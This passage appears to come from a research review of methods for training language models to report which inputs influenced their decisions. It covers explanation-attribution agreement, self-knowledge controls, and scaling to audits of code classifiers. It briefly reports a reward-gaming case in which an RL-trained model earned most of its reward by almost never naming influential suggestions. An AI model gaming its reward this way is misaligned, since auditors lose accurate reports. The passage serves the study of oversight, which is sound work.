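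| Topic of a news item | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Training the same model to classify the texts correctly, without explanations, barely changed its score for naming words on sentiment, which was 14.1%. Better classification therefore doesn't explain the gain there.

Most posts had no single word that could change the label, which limited the possible score for naming a sentiment word. On a sample of training posts, redacting the most influential word changed the larger model's label in only 30.4% of cases. With two possible labels, no other single word could do better. The trained model scored 25.5%, so it achieved about 70% of the possible gain: (25.5 − 14.0) / (30.4 − 14.0). This estimate is rough because the 25.5% and 30.4% figures come from different posts, and training also changed the model's classifications.

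Training the model to name single words also helped when it could name as many as it liked. Its score on sentiment rose from 23.4% to 43.5%, and it improved at each length from one to five words. Training to name sentiment words also improved its redactions and edits on sentiment. The gains were smaller on new tasks. Naming improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics, while training on redactions or edits gave no consistent benefit on new tasks.

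### Training explanations to agree with attributions

Attribution methods can also grade free-text explanations. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had language models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. The researchers used LIME or integrated gradients to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. An explanation is "self-consistent" if its scores rank the words similarly to the answer's scores.

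One question asked about sailing conditions, and the words "sails" and "windy" contributed most to the model's answer, "windy". The model's best explanation discussed wind filling the sails and had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the answer, compared with 0.08 for its worst, which focused on calm seas.

The researchers paired the best and worst explanations of each answer and trained the model to prefer the better one. On everyday-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206 under LIME and from 0.425 to 0.437 under integrated gradients. When they fine-tuned the model on only the best explanations, the LIME correlation fell to 0.107, so the improvement depended on including the worst explanations too.

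Training on one set of questions generally improved explanations on others. For example, a model trained on everyday-knowledge questions improved from 0.118 to 0.135 on difficult science questions. But the gains mostly disappeared when a model trained on LIME's rankings was scored with integrated gradients, a different attribution method. This is because the two methods ranked the same explanation best only about 20% of the time, as expected by chance with five explanations.

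The test also measures which words helped produce an explanation, but the explanation doesn't have to mention those words. A model could draw heavily on a logging call while writing about memory safety and still score well. An auditor who needs line numbers would have to test the explanation's claims separately.

### Self-knowledge or a rule of thumb?

A model trained to report influence accurately might learn to use information it already has about its own decisions, or it might learn a rule that anyone could apply, such as "name the user's suggestion if the question is obscure". Zhou and colleagues tested several simple alternatives and do not claim that CREDIT produces introspection.

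A rule that names a suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it does about as well as CREDIT for some models, and better for others, across all answers. On just the answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule can only score 0.50, while the trained models score 0.67–0.82.

A second alternative uses the untrained model's own assessment of whether it can answer the question. If it can't, the suggestion probably influenced its answer. For Qwen3-8B on the 500 new questions, this method scored 0.66 on answers that agreed with the suggestion, even with the cut-off that suited it best, compared with 0.80 for CREDIT.

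For answers that followed the suggestion, a small classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the model's own report raised this to 0.87. But when the classifier's input also included whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91, and the report added only 0.03. Most of the information in the report was therefore available to an outsider who knew the right answer. The trained model may mainly have learned to judge which questions it could have answered alone, which is a kind of self-knowledge about its general competence rather than about how it used a particular suggestion.

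The word-selection study listed the words in the model's successful explanations to check whether it was following a fixed rule. After training on sentiment, the model often chose words such as "not", "hate" and "love" for sentiment, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news topics. The researchers suggest that it had learned something more general than a fixed rule. However, a person who knew nothing about the model would make the same switch, because each set of words is plainly relevant to its task.

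A more direct control would train a second model on the first model's influence records and compare how accurately the two models report what influenced the first. Neither CREDIT nor the word-selection study includes this comparison. Li and colleagues made such a comparison with planted hints and found that models reported their own influences much more accurately than the second model did. The CHIVE experiments found no such advantage with more varied behaviour.

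Which explanation is right matters if the classifier starts to rely on something unusual. A selector that has learned to name dangerous-looking calls would still name them, while the reports of a selector with access to the decision might reflect the change. If the reports stay accurate on new inputs, an auditor may not care which explanation is right.

### From one hint to sixty lines

Several problems must be solved before these methods can train a model to choose among many lines. One is that CREDIT assumes each piece of information points to a known answer, such as "32 houses", but a line of code rarely does. Researchers would instead have to define a line's influence by a change in the label or score, as the word-selection study does.

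Redundant lines would also produce misleading training labels. A test that removes one line at a time would mark both logging calls in `save_name` as non-influential, because the other call would remain each time. Training on these labels would teach the selector to answer "none" even though the model's decision depends on the two calls together. The word-selection method would produce a tie among all seven lines and might choose any of them. Labels based on deleting groups of lines would solve this, but they require many more runs.

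Even single deletions require many runs of a prompted classifier. Running the intact function and 60 shortened versions four times each would take 244 runs per training example, or 2.44 million runs for 10,000 examples. A small classifier that always returns the same score for the same input would need only one run per version, a quarter as many. By comparison, CREDIT needs only four extra answers per question when there is one piece of information.

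Most lines in a long function probably have no influence, so a selector can be right about most of them without naming any. If three of 60 lines matter, it would be right about the other 57. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a model by reinforcement learning with a reward like Cheah and colleagues' but didn't balance the examples. About 79% of the cases were non-influential, so the model could earn most of the reward by never naming anything. After training, it named only 2% of influential suggestions.

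Performance also falls when the prompt contains conflicting pieces of information. With two such pieces, the trained Qwen3-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75, up from 0.64 before training, but a simple rule that named whichever piece matched the answer scored 0.84. When the influential piece was an answer from another AI system, the trained Qwen models named it in only 8–9% of cases.

For a single suggestion, rerunning the model is more accurate than asking a model trained to report influence. One extra answer without the suggestion reproduces the four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is slightly optimistic because that answer is one of the four. A trained report would save far more computation on a 60-line function, because a full check requires rerunning the classifier for every line and for many combinations of lines.
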